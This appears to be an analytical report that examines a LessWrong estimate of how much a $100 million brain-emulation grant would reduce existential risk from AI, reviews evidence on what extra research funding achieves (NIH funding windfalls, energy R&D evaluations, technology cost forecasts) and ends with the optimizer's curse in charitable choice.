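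Of all these projects, a wiring map probably has the smallest spillover for its cost, but it leaves the harder half of emulation undone. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* describes a widening gap between the size of the brains researchers can map and their ability to record activity in them. A donor who wants a human emulation that can learn must eventually fund research into how human neurons learn, which is the knowledge Byrnes and the article's author most want to keep from AI developers.

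## What would another $100 million for brain emulation be worth?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the 2026 LessWrong post that puts the effect on AI at about a day, also estimates how much a $100 million grant would reduce existential risk. The author describes this estimate as rough and deliberately stylised, and worked with an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote most of the appendices. The news aggregator PulseAugur gives the author's username as djbinder in its summary, *Whole brain emulation unlikely to aid AI transition, study finds*.

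Another $100 million for brain emulation would reduce existential risk by an estimated 0.03 basis points, or three chances in a million (0.3 basis points per billion dollars).

### When emulation would help

The author expects AGI to arrive before emulation and to do almost any mental work better and more cheaply. If AI then kept improving, emulations finished a year or more later would come too late to matter. They could reduce risk only if governments recognised the danger, halted AI development worldwide, and kept it halted until somebody had built emulations and put them to use.

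On this view, a grant made today helps only if it gets emulation finished before a halt collapses instead of just after. The estimate multiplies four numbers:

risk reduction = (increase in the chance that emulation arrives before the halt collapses) × (chance that emulations would be useful) × (chance of a halt, if they would be) × (risk reduction if they arrive in time)

The author's figures are 0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 basis points = 0.03 basis points.

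### How much time the grant saves

The author first estimates how much sooner emulation would be ready after AGI arrives.

| AGI arrives in | Other spending on emulation by then | Grant's share of the total | Months saved by the whole field | Months saved by the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 years | $250 million | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 years | $600 million | 15% | 2 | 0.3 |
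| 20 years | $3 billion | 3% | 3 | 0.1 |

If AGI is further away, the field has more time to do something useful, but $100 million is a smaller share of its total spending. These two effects roughly cancel, and the author uses a figure of 0.3 months, or about nine days.

The savings are small because AGI could redo most of today's intellectual work very quickly. Functional modelling would be the slowest remaining step, and the author thinks researchers can't do much of it without AI that is close to AGI. Researchers could map a mouse brain now, but the map would help later only if they happened to record the right molecules, and they can't tell which molecules are the right ones without a functional model.

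The top row of the table is hard to reconcile with the author's expectation elsewhere in the post that even $1 billion would have basically no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away, because new laboratories take years to hire and train people. The calculation also credits the grant with an average share of what the field achieves, but a donor needs to know how much the extra money adds. Suppose the months saved grow with the square root of spending, and the field would save 2 months with $700 million in total, including the grant. Without the grant it would save 1.85 months, so the grant adds 0.15 months, compared with an average share of 0.3.

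The saving could also be larger than 0.3 months. The author assumes that scanning a mouse and making microscopes would happen alongside functional modelling and cause no delay. But the post's schedule includes two to four months of mouse tests after the first modelling results, and another two to four for the human scan. Work done today that shortened the mouse tests by two weeks would alone save more than 0.3 months.

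### A halt that lasts just long enough

Suppose that a halt has a constant chance, h, of collapsing each month, and that emulation takes T months to build once the halt begins. The chance that the halt lasts that long is e^(−hT), where e is about 2.718. Finishing D months sooner makes a difference only if the halt would have collapsed during those D months, so

gain ≈ h × D × e^(−hT)

The gain is small if the halt is very stable, because h is small and emulation would almost certainly arrive in time anyway, and also if the halt is very unstable, because e^(−hT) is tiny and the halt would probably collapse long before emulation was ready. The gain is largest when h = 1/T, so that the halt's expected length equals the time needed to build an emulation. This maximum is D/(eT). With T = 12 months and D = 0.3 months, it is 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9 per cent.

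| Expected length of the halt | Chance that it lasts 12 months | Gain from saving 0.3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.18 points |
| 6 months | 14% | 0.68 points |
| 1 year | 37% | 0.92 points |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.41 points |
| 20 years | 95% | 0.12 points |

The author doubts the halt would be so conveniently timed and uses a gain of 0.3 points. This gain corresponds in the formula to an expected length of either about seven years or less than four months.

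The formula counts emulation as a success even if the halt ends the day after emulation succeeds. If emulations needed two years of work before they made anyone safer, the halt would have to last 36 months instead of 12, and the largest possible gain would fall to 0.31 points.

The limit of 0.9 also depends on the monthly chance of collapse being constant. A treaty might instead expire on a known date. If emulation were equally likely to arrive at any time in the 24 months around that date, saving 0.3 months would add 0.3/24, or 1.25 percentage points.

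### A one per cent chance

The author gives a 10 per cent chance that emulations would be useful in principle, meaning that copies of particular trusted people would make the world safer in a way that nothing cheaper could. If so, the author gives a 10 per cent chance that world politics would allow a halt. The chance of both is therefore 1 per cent.

The low figure for usefulness rests partly on how many emulations the world could run. The post projects a world stock of AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s at the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later. At 20,000 chips per emulation, 1 per cent of the stock could run 20 emulations at the end of 2026 and 50 at the end of 2027. A halt might free many of the chips that companies now use to develop AI, but even the whole stock could run only 2,000 emulations at the end of 2026 and 5,000 a year later. To be useful, they would have to do something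 that a few thousand living experts could not, such as let copies of one trusted person fill every sensitive post.

In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes argues that preventing AGI forever would require shutting down AI-related basic research worldwide, which he considers extremely unlikely. He points out that anyone can still legally do basic research that might make uranium enrichment cheap. The article's author replies that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay AGI significantly, though not forever. Both are discussing halts much longer than the 12 months in the estimate, so Byrnes's doubts are only weak evidence against a halt of a year or two.

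The last number, 1,000 basis points, means getting emulations before the halt collapsed would cut existential risk by 10 percentage points. The post calls this estimate "reasonable and generous" in a world where emulations are very valuable, but also says it is very underconstrained.

### Smaller and larger grants

The author repeats the calculation for a tenth of the money and for ten times as much.

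| Grant | Months saved | Reduction in existential risk | Rate per billion dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.15 | 0.015 basis points | 1.5 basis points |
| $100 million | 0.3 | 0.03 basis points | 0.3 basis points |
| $1 billion | 0.5 | 0.05 basis points | 0.05 basis points |

The author thinks that $10 million might meet the threshold for funding and that $1 billion would fall well short of it, but gives no number for the threshold. Since the author also thinks early investment in emulation is probably not cost-effective, the threshold is presumably between 0.3 and 1.5 basis points per billion dollars.

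These rates are averages over the whole grant, and the later dollars achieve much less. Raising a grant from $10 million to $100 million costs $90 million and saves another 0.15 months, a rate of 0.17 basis points per billion. For an increase from $100 million to $1 billion, the rate on the extra money is about 0.02.

The bar is high. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, reducing its probability by 0.03 basis points would save 24,000 lives on average, at about $4,200 each. Most public spending saves far fewer lives per dollar. The post's conclusion makes sense only if other work on existential risk would do more good with the same money.

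### Changing the inputs

Because the estimate is a product, an error in any one number changes the answer by the same factor.

| Change to the author's figures | Reduction from $100 million | Rate per billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 basis points | 0.3 basis points |
| The halt has the most favourable length | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| The combined chance of useful emulations and a halt is 10% instead of 1% | 0.3 | 3 |
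| The grant saves 3 months instead of 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 |
| The combined chance is 10% and the grant saves 3 months | 3 | 30 |
| All four numbers are twice as large | 0.5 | 5 |
| All four numbers are half as large | 0.002 | 0.02 |

Raising the combined chance tenfold requires more than mild optimism. If the chance that emulations are useful stayed at 10 per cent, a halt would have to be certain, or both chances could rise to about 32 per cent. Saving three months is even harder to defend on the author's figures, because that is as much as the whole field would save in 20 years.

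Smaller disagreements also compound. If one person doubled each of the author's four numbers and another halved them, their answers would differ by a factor of 256.

The inputs with the best evidence matter least. T, the time needed to build an emulation, is put at 12 months, based partly on laboratory experience, such as how long neurons take to mature in a dish and how fast microscopes work. Doubling T would halve the largest possible gain from 0.92 to 0.46 points, still more than the 0.3 the author uses. Zanichelli and colleagues' head count shows that the field is small, but it does not measure how many months of its work would still be useful after AGI. The months saved by the whole field, the 0.3-point gain, both 10 per cent chances and the 1,000 basis points are judgements.

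### The cost of a day

The estimate leaves out any harm from bringing AI forward, which the author considers negligible at about a day for $100 million. But the benefit is also tiny. The post doesn't compare the two, although its figures are enough to calculate a break-even value. If a year's faster AI adds x basis points of existential risk, a day adds x/365. The day's harm cancels the whole benefit when

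x = 0.03 × 365 ≈ 11 basis points

A donor who thinks getting AI a year sooner would raise existential risk by more than about a tenth of a percentage point should therefore expect the grant to do net harm. The threshold is low because emulation helps only in the 1 per cent of cases where it is useful and a halt occurs, whereas faster AI could add risk in nearly all cases.

| AI arrives sooner by | Added risk from a year's faster AI at which the grant breaks even |
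|---|---|
| 0.2 days (the post's low estimate) | 55 basis points |
| 0.8 days (its central estimate) | 14 basis points |
| 4 days (its high estimate) | 2.7 basis points |
| 80 days (if emulation research is 100 times as useful to AI developers as average neuroscience) | 0.14 basis points |

Plausible views fall on both sides of these values. In Beckstead's illustration, getting AI a year sooner slightly reduces the total risk, so the spillover would do good. But suppose someone puts the risk from AI at 20 per cent and thinks one less year of preparation would raise it by a twentieth, which is 100 basis points of harm. Getting AI a day sooner would then do 0.27 basis points of harm, nine times the benefit, and the grant would be worth about −2.4 basis points per billion dollars.

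### The case for a higher figure

The post assumes that the halt begins after AGI exists, so that AI can help build emulations in about a year. Governments might instead stop AI development earlier. One commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* thinks that funding emulation would be the safest option after a ban on AGI research. Without AGI's help, emulation would probably take decades, but early money would make much more difference, since $100 million is several times what the field now receives in a year.

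Suppose such a ban had an expected length of 25 years, emulation would take 25 years under it, and the grant would bring emulation forward by one year. The gain would be 1/(2.718 × 25), or about 1.5 percentage points. With the author's other figures unchanged, the grant would be worth about 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, five times the original estimate. However, Byrnes's doubts apply much more strongly to a ban this long. If the chance of such a ban were 2 per cent instead of 10, the advantage would disappear.

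A small programme might also lead to a much larger one. Schons projects that, if researchers successfully emulate a brain of under a million neurons, the first convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion and the first human one tens of billions. He warns that the costs could easily be ten times higher. A $100 million grant couldn't pay for either, but it might help produce the early success that persuades governments or companies to pay. If it had a 5 per cent chance of attracting a programme that saved six months, the expected saving would rise from 0.3 months to 0.6. Some of that gain would disappear if the larger programme took money from other useful work.

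Emulation research may also be worth funding for benefits that aren't measured in basis points. Schons argues that an emulation would be as easy to manipulate as a computer model while keeping the biological realism of a nervous system, so scientists could use it to study disease and consciousness. Brown, a researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute, thinks serious work on emulation could be tremendously valuable because it would make neuroscientists face some of their field's most basic problems. Brown also warns that people could harm themselves by giving up their health or agency for a digital model that isn't really them.

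If emulation research did as much good as average science, Clancy's estimate implies that spending $100 million on it would be worth as much as giving $7 billion to people who earn $50,000 a year. That alone might justify the grant. But a donor who wants these benefits should compare emulation with other brain research, and would have little reason to insist on emulating a whole human brain. Davy Deng, a doctoral student, thinks a small worm is the most promising place to start.

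### The case for a negative figure

The main reason to expect a negative value is the argument about partial emulations in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. If that argument is right, the 80-day row of the break-even table is closer to the truth than the 0.8-day row, and almost any harm from faster AI would outweigh the benefit.

A ban on AI research wouldn't remove this problem. When a commenter favoured funding emulation under a ban, the article's author replied that emulation research "is AGI research". A long pause is hard to maintain partly because people can keep discovering powerful new methods with little computing power, and emulation research could produce such methods while looking harmless.

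A small rise in h, the halt's monthly chance of collapse, would cancel the grant's benefit. Under the formula for the halt, saving D months has the same effect on the chance of success as reducing h by a fraction D/T, which is 0.3/12, or 2.5 per cent. If discoveries from the grant raised h from 8 per cent to 8.2 per cent, emulation would be no more likely to arrive in time than without the grant.

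Emulations might also do harm after they arrive. Another commenter on the article expects that people who enhance their own emulated minds will become far more powerful than everyone else, and notes that very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well. If emulations had a 60 per cent chance of cutting existential risk by 1,000 basis points and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by 1,500, getting them in time would be worth nothing on average. Someone could also make many copies of an emulation to make them suffer. The post explicitly leaves out the moral status of emulations and any further harm they might do during or after the transition.

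### Comparisons that need fewer guesses

Some of the estimate's implications would hold even if 0.3 basis points per billion were wrong by a factor of 100. For example, the $10 million grant achieves five times as much per dollar as the $100 million one, whatever the chance of a halt and however much emulations would reduce risk. Those two numbers are the same for both grants and cancel out, so the comparison depends only on how quickly the months saved per dollar fall as spending grows. Someone much more hopeful about emulation than the author therefore still has reason to fund the first few projects before a large programme, unless the field needs an expensive machine that a small grant can't buy.

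The same method works for comparing a grant for emulation with one that makes a halt more likely. If a halt would last a year on average, saving 0.3 months does as much good as raising the chance of a halt from 10 per cent to 10.25 per cent. This comparison doesn't depend on how useful emulations would be, but it counts only the benefit that comes through emulations. A halt might also give people time to make designed AI safer, so the break-even increase is probably smaller than 0.25 percentage points. Anyone who wants emulations as a protection against AI should find out what $100 million could do for a halt before spending it on emulation research.

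## What evidence shows what extra research money achieves?

Most of the numbers in the estimate for emulation are one person's judgement about what extra money would do. The effect of extra money is hard to measure even for past research. Funders tend to give more to fields that look promising, so well-funded fields may produce more discoveries even if the last few million dollars achieved nothing. To find out what the extra money did, researchers need to estimate what the same field would have produced without it.

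### Grants that depend partly on luck

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, found a way to measure what extra money achieves at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of research in the world. The NIH has 27 institutes and centres, most of which deal with a disease or a part of the body. Under its rules, one research area sometimes gets more money than another for reasons that have little to do with how promising the areas are.

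Each committee of scientists scores and ranks the applications on one scientific topic, such as cell signalling. Each institute then lists all the applications for its own disease in order of these ranks and funds them from the top until its budget runs out. An application's rank depends on the others its committee reviews, so a good one may miss the cut-off because its competitors were unusually strong.

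The researchers looked at the 25 applications on either side of each cut-off. If only luck decided which of these were funded, each research area could expect funding for half of its applications in that range, and an area that won funding for more than half got more money than expected. Suppose a cancer institute has ten applications near its cut-off, five on cell signalling and five on tumour physiology, each asking for $2 million. Each topic can expect $5 million. If the institute funds two projects on cell signalling and three on tumour physiology, cell signalling gets $1 million less than expected and tumour physiology $1 million more. Comparing the later patents of lucky and unlucky areas then shows what the extra money achieved.

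Azoulay and colleagues applied this method to 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005 and to patents up to 2012. They estimated that an extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more private patents, or about one for every two or three grants. They counted all private patents that drew on similar research, including those that cited no NIH work. The estimate therefore accounts for any patents lost because companies cut their own research when the government paid for it.

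The estimate isn't very precise, with a standard error of 1.37 and a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0 to 5.3 patents. A simpler comparison that did not use windfalls gave 3.6, and a 2015 working paper by Azoulay and colleagues gave 2.3. The assumption about luck is better supported, because among 8,704 funded grants near the cut-offs, better-ranked ones did not produce significantly more papers or patents.

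### The next grant and the average grant

The same data show that the return on extra money can be well below the average return. The average research area received about $41 million, and companies obtained 24.8 patents related to its work. That is 6.1 patents for each $10 million, but an extra $10 million added only 2.7.

| Private patents counted | Average for each $10 million | Added by an extra $10 million |
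|---|---|---|
| All that drew on similar research | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| Only those citing NIH-funded research | 3.2 | 2.3 |

Dividing total patents by total funding would overestimate the effect of the next $10 million by a factor of 2.3 in the top row and 1.4 in the bottom row. Part of the overestimate in the top row comes from patents that companies would have obtained anyway. Diminishing returns may explain much of the rest.

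Averages can also rank two kinds of benefit in the wrong order. The average area had about 20% more related patents for its own disease than for other diseases. But by the windfall estimates, extra money added about 50% more patents for other diseases than for the area's own. The evidence for this reversal is weak, because both estimates are imprecise and the simpler comparison keeps the original order. Still, it shows why a funder should measure the effect of extra money directly.

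The NIH's institutes differ even more in their average results. Fifteen years after funding, over 60 per cent of grants from the institute for allergy and infectious diseases had led to research that a patent cited, compared with 20 per cent of grants from the institute for mental health. Azoulay and colleagues warn against concluding that money achieves more in infectious disease. Patentable discoveries are easier to make in some fields, and the institutes fund different kinds of research.

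Sampat's *Taking Stock*, a review of the economics of medical research funding, reports Danielle Li and Leila Agha's finding that, across all funded grants, projects with better reviewer scores led to more papers, more highly cited papers and more patents. It also describes a reanalysis of the data by other researchers, who found that scores predicted much less near the strict cut-offs of recent decades. A funder's worst-scored grant is therefore probably worse than its average grant, but about as good as the best-scored proposal it rejects. A small budget increase should fund research about as good as what the funder already supports at the cut-off.

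The terms of a grant may matter as well as its size. Sampat describes a comparison between NIH researchers and similar ones funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder that supports people for longer and lets them change direction. The Hughes researchers wrote more novel and highly cited papers, and also had more flops. The two groups may have differed in ways the matching missed, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from a funding windfall.

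The value of the extra patents is much harder to estimate. Azoulay and colleagues found that $10 million added 0.054 patents connected with approved drugs. An approved drug has about eight patents, so they divided by eight, which gives about 0.007 of a drug and $23 million in lifetime sales. At that rate, one more drug costs about $1.5 billion in grants. But if all eight inventions were essential, each patent should get full credit for its drug, and the cost falls to about $185 million. The researchers declined to give a rate of return because these calculations involve so much guesswork. Sales can also be a poor measure of how much patients benefit, and many useful discoveries never lead to a patent.

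*Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals* reaches a similar sum by a different method. It adds up what the NIH spent on 86 new drug targets (the molecules in the body that drugs act on), including trials of drugs that failed, and finds an average of $1.44 billion before the first drug for each target reached the market. The agreement is probably a coincidence. The $1.44 billion is the average of all the NIH spending behind a drug, so spending that much again would not necessarily produce another one.

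### What a 40 per cent cut would have removed

In 2025, the US government proposed cutting the NIH's budget by nearly 40 per cent. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* describes a study in *Science* by Azoulay, Clancy, Li and Sampat of what such a cut would have done in the past. They used the NIH's priority lists from 1980 to 2007 to identify the bottom 40 per cent of funded research, which they called "at-risk". They then looked for links between this research and the 557 small-molecule drugs (compact compounds, often taken as pills) approved from 2000 to 2023. Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) gives the counts.

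| Link to the NIH | Drugs | Share of all 557 |
|---|---|---|
| A patent directly acknowledges an NIH grant | 40 | 7% |
| A patent directly acknowledges an at-risk grant | 14 | 3% |
| A patent cites NIH-funded research | 331 | 59% |
| A patent cites at-risk research | 286 | 51% |
| At least a quarter of citations are to at-risk research | 65 | 12% |

Some of the 51 per cent of drugs might have been developed even without this funding. A patent may cite a paper only as background, and another team might have made the same discovery with other money. The researchers acknowledge that a citation doesn't prove a drug depended on the research.

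The figure also depends heavily on how many papers each patent cites. Suppose every NIH-funded paper has an independent 40 per cent chance of coming from an at-risk grant. A drug whose patents cite four such papers has an 87 per cent chance of citing at least one at-risk paper. In the study, 86 per cent of the drugs whose patents cited any NIH research also had a citation to at-risk research. The result would therefore look much the same if at-risk papers were spread evenly through the literature and none of them was essential. The stricter test in the bottom row of the table reduces this problem but doesn't solve it, because a single cited paper can contain the crucial discovery.

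The 2019 estimate also illustrates the difference between linked drugs and lost ones. It implies that cutting funding by 1 per cent reduces private patents by about 0.44 per cent. If that relationship held for large changes, a 40 per cent cut would reduce these patents by about 20 per cent. This figure is unreliable because the earlier work concerned "small changes at the margin", as Azoulay told Fierce Biotech in *'Alternative history' of the NIH shows how a 40% budget cut may thwart new medicines*. A huge cut might close laboratories and end careers that would survive a small one.

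The study may also understate what the NIH contributes. It leaves out vaccines, medical devices, drugs made from living cells, and cases where one discovery led to another before anyone applied for a patent. *Study: Planned budget cuts would hurt drug development badly* describes the study's assumption about how the cuts would fall across the institutes as a big simplification.

In *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, Clancy reports no evidence that links to at-risk grants, which reviewers had given low priority, were of lower quality than links to other grants. Low priority alone was therefore a poor reason to think these projects would lead nowhere.

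### Comparing a programme with no programme

In 2001, the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, looked back at 39 Department of Energy programmes on energy efficiency and fossil fuels. International Information Programs' *National Research Council Survey on U.S. Energy Efficiency Programs* (2001) reports that the programmes had cost $13 billion and produced $40 billion in economic benefits. That is an average of about $3 for every dollar spent, but returns may have varied widely between programmes. If one programme had produced $30 billion of the benefits for $1 billion, the other 38 together would have cost $12 billion and produced only $10 billion.

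Congress also wanted a method for judging research that was still under way. The National Research Council's *Prospective Evaluation of Applied Energy Research and Development at DOE (Phase Two)* (2007) applied such a method to six Department of Energy research activities. A panel of experts works with a consultant to draw a simple decision tree showing the main things that could go right or wrong in the laboratory and in the market. The panel then estimates the benefits under the government's standard energy forecast, under high oil and gas prices, and under limits on carbon emissions. It must also consider whether somebody else would do the work if the government did not.

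An invented example shows why that last question matters. Suppose a $100 million programme has a 0.4 chance of producing a better engine. If it succeeds, manufacturers have a 0.5 chance of adopting the engine, which would be worth $2 billion. The expected benefit is 0.4 × 0.5 × $2 billion = $400 million, four times the cost. But if companies working alone would have a 0.3 chance of producing the engine, the expected benefit without the programme is $300 million. The programme then adds only $100 million and breaks even. If limits on carbon emissions raised the chance of adoption to 0.9, the programme would add $180 million.

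The National Research Council asked its panels to set the probabilities independently instead of carrying out an ordinary programme review. This gives some protection against managers who are too hopeful about their own projects. Such panels need not be expensive. The National Academies, to which the council belongs, expected a panel on car technology to hold two two-day meetings and write a report of about ten pages.

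The National Research Council says the method should help officials decide which programmes to continue, expand, scale back or end. It is better suited to deciding whether to continue or end a programme, because it compares having the whole programme with not having it. To decide whether to expand the engine programme, the panel would also have to estimate its chance of success with a larger budget.

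### Asking experts about different budgets

Erin Baker, Laura Diaz Anadon, Gabriel Chan and others have used expert elicitations to estimate how a technology's cost or chance of success would change with its research budget. In these structured interviews, specialists give probabilities for several budgets. Comparing the answers for two budgets shows what the specialists expect the extra money to achieve, so this method comes closer to measuring leverage than a forecast for a single budget does.

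The figures in this table are invented.

| | Chance of success with $50 million a year | With $100 million a year | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar cell | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| Battery | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

The solar cell has much better prospects at either budget. But if the two technologies would be equally valuable, the extra $50 million does three times as much good when spent on the battery. Published elicitations that clearly show this reversal for two real technologies are hard to find, so the case for looking out for it still rests mostly on arithmetic.

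An expert who misjudges a technology's chances of success can still estimate correctly how much extra money would improve them. Someone who overestimated the battery's chances by 0.1 at both budgets would still put the gain at 0.12. Overestimating both chances by 50% would raise the estimated gain to 0.18. The most harmful mistake is to overestimate the chances only at the larger budget, and experts who hope to receive the money have a reason to do so.

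### How accurate are forecasts of technology?

Forecasts of a technology's cost are easier to check, because the actual cost eventually becomes known. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, used existing expert forecasts for six energy technologies. They generated the forecasts that simple models would have made at various past dates, then compared both sets with actual costs in 2019.

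The models extrapolated past trends. Some used Wright's law, under which the cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, as it has for solar panels. Others used a version of Moore's law, under which the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. The models' central forecasts were closer to the real costs than the experts' were, and the models' ranges included the real costs more often. But nearly all the forecasts, from both models and experts, underestimated progress.

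Meng and colleagues suggest that new policies and market conditions across the energy industry were a likely reason for the forecasting errors. An expert who overestimated the price of solar panels may therefore have understood the technology but misjudged how much governments would support it. In the study's forecasts for 2030, experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, despite their worse record.

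*A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) also reports that reviews of past forecasts often find them inaccurate and seriously overconfident, with too many real values outside the ranges that experts gave. Experts do respond to new information. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs by 2050* describes a second survey, after five years in which costs had fallen, where experts thought wind power might become cheaper than previously expected. But *Clean technology cost projections* notes that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

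Reputation may be part of the explanation. Gambhir, a researcher quoted by Quartz, said that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80 per cent fall in ten years, even though solar power has already had one. Quartz also reports that solar prices rose in early 2021 because an essential material had become expensive, so even a steep downward trend is not guaranteed to continue.

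Experts have made the same kind of mistake about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert in its surveys was substantially underestimating progress.

The comparison of energy forecasts does not show that experts underestimate every technology. Anadon, who worked on it, warned in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that it covered one period and a group of related technologies. It also had to use technologies whose costs could be observed in 2019. A kind of reactor that experts had high hopes for but nobody managed to build, for example, would have no cost to compare with their forecasts. Such tests therefore probably leave out failed technologies, which are the ones on which experts were too optimistic.

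### A good forecast can hide a bad estimate of the effect of money

A forecaster can predict a technology's progress correctly and still be wrong about what funding does. Suppose an expert says that a battery will cost $100 in ten years on the present budget and $80 if the budget doubles. The government doubles the budget, and the battery ends up costing $80. Nobody can observe what it would have cost on the old budget, and if that was also $80, the extra money made no difference to the cost.

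Wright's law and Moore's law, which Meng and colleagues tested, raise the same problem. Suppose total production of a device doubles every two years, and its cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling, or about 11 per cent a year. Under either law, the device will cost 33 per cent as much in ten years as it does now. Now suppose a government is considering a programme that would fit one more doubling into those ten years. The programme would bring the cost down to 26 per cent under Wright's law, but leave it at 33 per cent under Moore's law, in which cost depends only on time. If production has always grown at the same rate, years of accurate forecasts can't show which law correctly predicts the programme's effect.

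The NIH study addresses this problem by comparing many research areas. If luck really decided which areas got windfalls, the areas that missed out show what the lucky ones would have produced on average without the money, though not what any single area would have produced. A funder could also use such studies to test experts' judgement about extra money, by asking them to predict the effect of the windfalls before they see the results and then checking whose predictions were accurate.

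### What carries over to emulation?

The windfall method needs thousands of comparable research decisions and a countable result. Brain emulation is too small a field to have either. At the rates in the NIH study, $100 million would produce about 27 private patents and 0.07 approved drugs, but we can't use those rates to estimate how many months sooner the same money would lead to an emulation.

The study also left out grants made in response to NIH calls for research on a chosen topic, although an organised emulation programme would probably look more like those. The historical evidence on directed research is mixed. Sampat describes how American officials directed medical research towards urgent needs during the Second World War, with results that included the mass production of penicillin. But according to a 1965 review of the NIH, its directed programmes were "considerably more variable"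 in quality than its ordinary grants. Many of the wartime advances also relied on pre-war basic research, and emulation still lacks some of its basic science, above all an account of how neurons learn.

Two of the NIH findings seem relevant as warnings. Over half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for, so work on one problem often helps with another. This makes Shulman's worry about spillovers more plausible, though it doesn't show how much AI developers would learn from brain research. Results were also slow to appear. Within ten years, only about 20 per cent of grants from 1980 to 1985 had led to research that a patent cited, and the figure for grants from the early 1990s was heading for nearly 40 per cent. If emulation research is as slow to find a use, and AGI is 5 to 10 years away, much of what a grant achieves will come too late to affect which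 technology arrives first.

The National Research Council's method would be easier to apply to emulation than its results would be. The LessWrong estimate already multiplies a series of probabilities, as a decision tree does. A panel that included neuroscientists, microscope engineers, AI researchers and treaty specialists could estimate each probability separately, and would at least show which ones informed people disagree about. It would also have to judge what Flourish, Astera Neuro and other funders will do anyway. The panel would cost very little compared with a $100 million grant, because it takes only a few days.

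Such a panel would probably give poor estimates if asked directly for the price of a human emulation. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* notes that experts have done especially poorly at forecasting the costs of very new technologies. They are better at judging features such as how complex a design is and how much each copy has to vary. Researchers can use the record of older technologies with similar features to estimate how fast the cost will fall. When one team tested this method on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent.

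That approach might help with brain scanning, which would use many identical microscopes to repeat the same task. It is much less suited to functional modelling, because researchers have to make a discovery only once, so its cost doesn't fall steadily with practice.

Even for scanning, cost projections depend heavily on which experience is counted. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for making hydrogen, found that reasonable models could give very different projections from the same rate of learning, depending on how far experience with one version of a technology helps with others. Suppose mapping a neuron costs $100 now, and the cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of the number mapped. After ten doublings on mouse brains, it would cost about $11. The first human map would then start at $11 a neuron if all of that experience carried over to human brains,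 or $100 if none did. At those prices, a whole brain would cost roughly $0.9 trillion or $8.6 trillion.

A donor could learn more by asking about nearer goals. For example, experts could estimate the chance that, within five years, somebody will produce an emulated fly that learns, both on the field's present budget and with another $10 million a year. Five years later, the donor could check the forecasts for whichever budget the field actually had. Experts who forecast well would deserve more trust about emulated mice, but the donor would still know little about how well they judge whether a human emulation could be trusted with power or how long governments would keep AI development halted.

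## How should one act on estimates that cannot be checked?

A donor comparing projects has to estimate even things that nobody can check in advance, and the project with the highest estimate will usually do worse than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even if every estimate is right on average. A project can rank first because it is good or because somebody overestimated it, and usually both reasons contribute.

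Suppose ten projects are each worth 100, and a donor estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 50. The largest of ten such errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the project with the highest estimate looks worth about 100 + 1.54 × 50 = 177, but the donor who funds it gets only 100. The highest estimate would be about 142 with three projects and about 202 with thirty, because a longer list gives more chances for a large overestimate.

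*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the donor in such a case has an inflated estimate but hasn't necessarily made a bad choice. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the project that looks best is still the best bet. But if some are much less reliable than others, the donor will tend to pick from the unreliable ones. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated 15 "grounded" and 15 "speculative" charities. The true effects of both kinds came from the same distribution, but the errors for the speculative ones were four times as large. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93 per cent of the time. A donor who ignored the speculative charities and chose the best-looking grounded one would have saved nearly twice as many lives on average.

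One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worries that comparisons between causes have this problem, because people are far less certain about the value of AI safety research than about the short-term benefits of giving cash to the poor.

### Correcting for the curse

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the donor would expect of such a project before seeing the estimate. If the prior and the errors are both normally distributed, the calculation is

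corrected value = prior mean + k × (estimate − prior mean)

k = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

The prior variance measures how much the true values of projects differ, and the error variance measures how far estimates tend to be from the true values. In the ten-project example, the true values don't differ at all, so k is zero and every adjusted estimate is 100.

The correction can also reverse a ranking. In this table the prior has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50.

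| | Solid estimate | Shaky estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value | 160 | 300 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 25 | 150 |
| k | 2,500 / 3,125 = 0.8 | 2,500 / 25,000 = 0.1 |
| Corrected value | 148 | 120 |

The shaky project would need an estimate above 580 to win. But this result depends on the prior. If the true values of such projects vary more, with a standard deviation of 150 instead of 50, k rises to 0.5 and the project's corrected value rises to 200. Rough estimates alone therefore don't justify heavily discounting a field, because the true differences between its projects may also be large.

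The correction also raises estimates that are below the prior mean. If the LessWrong estimate for emulation is lower than a donor would expect from a typical project to reduce existential risk, and its inputs are mostly guesses, the donor should raise it.

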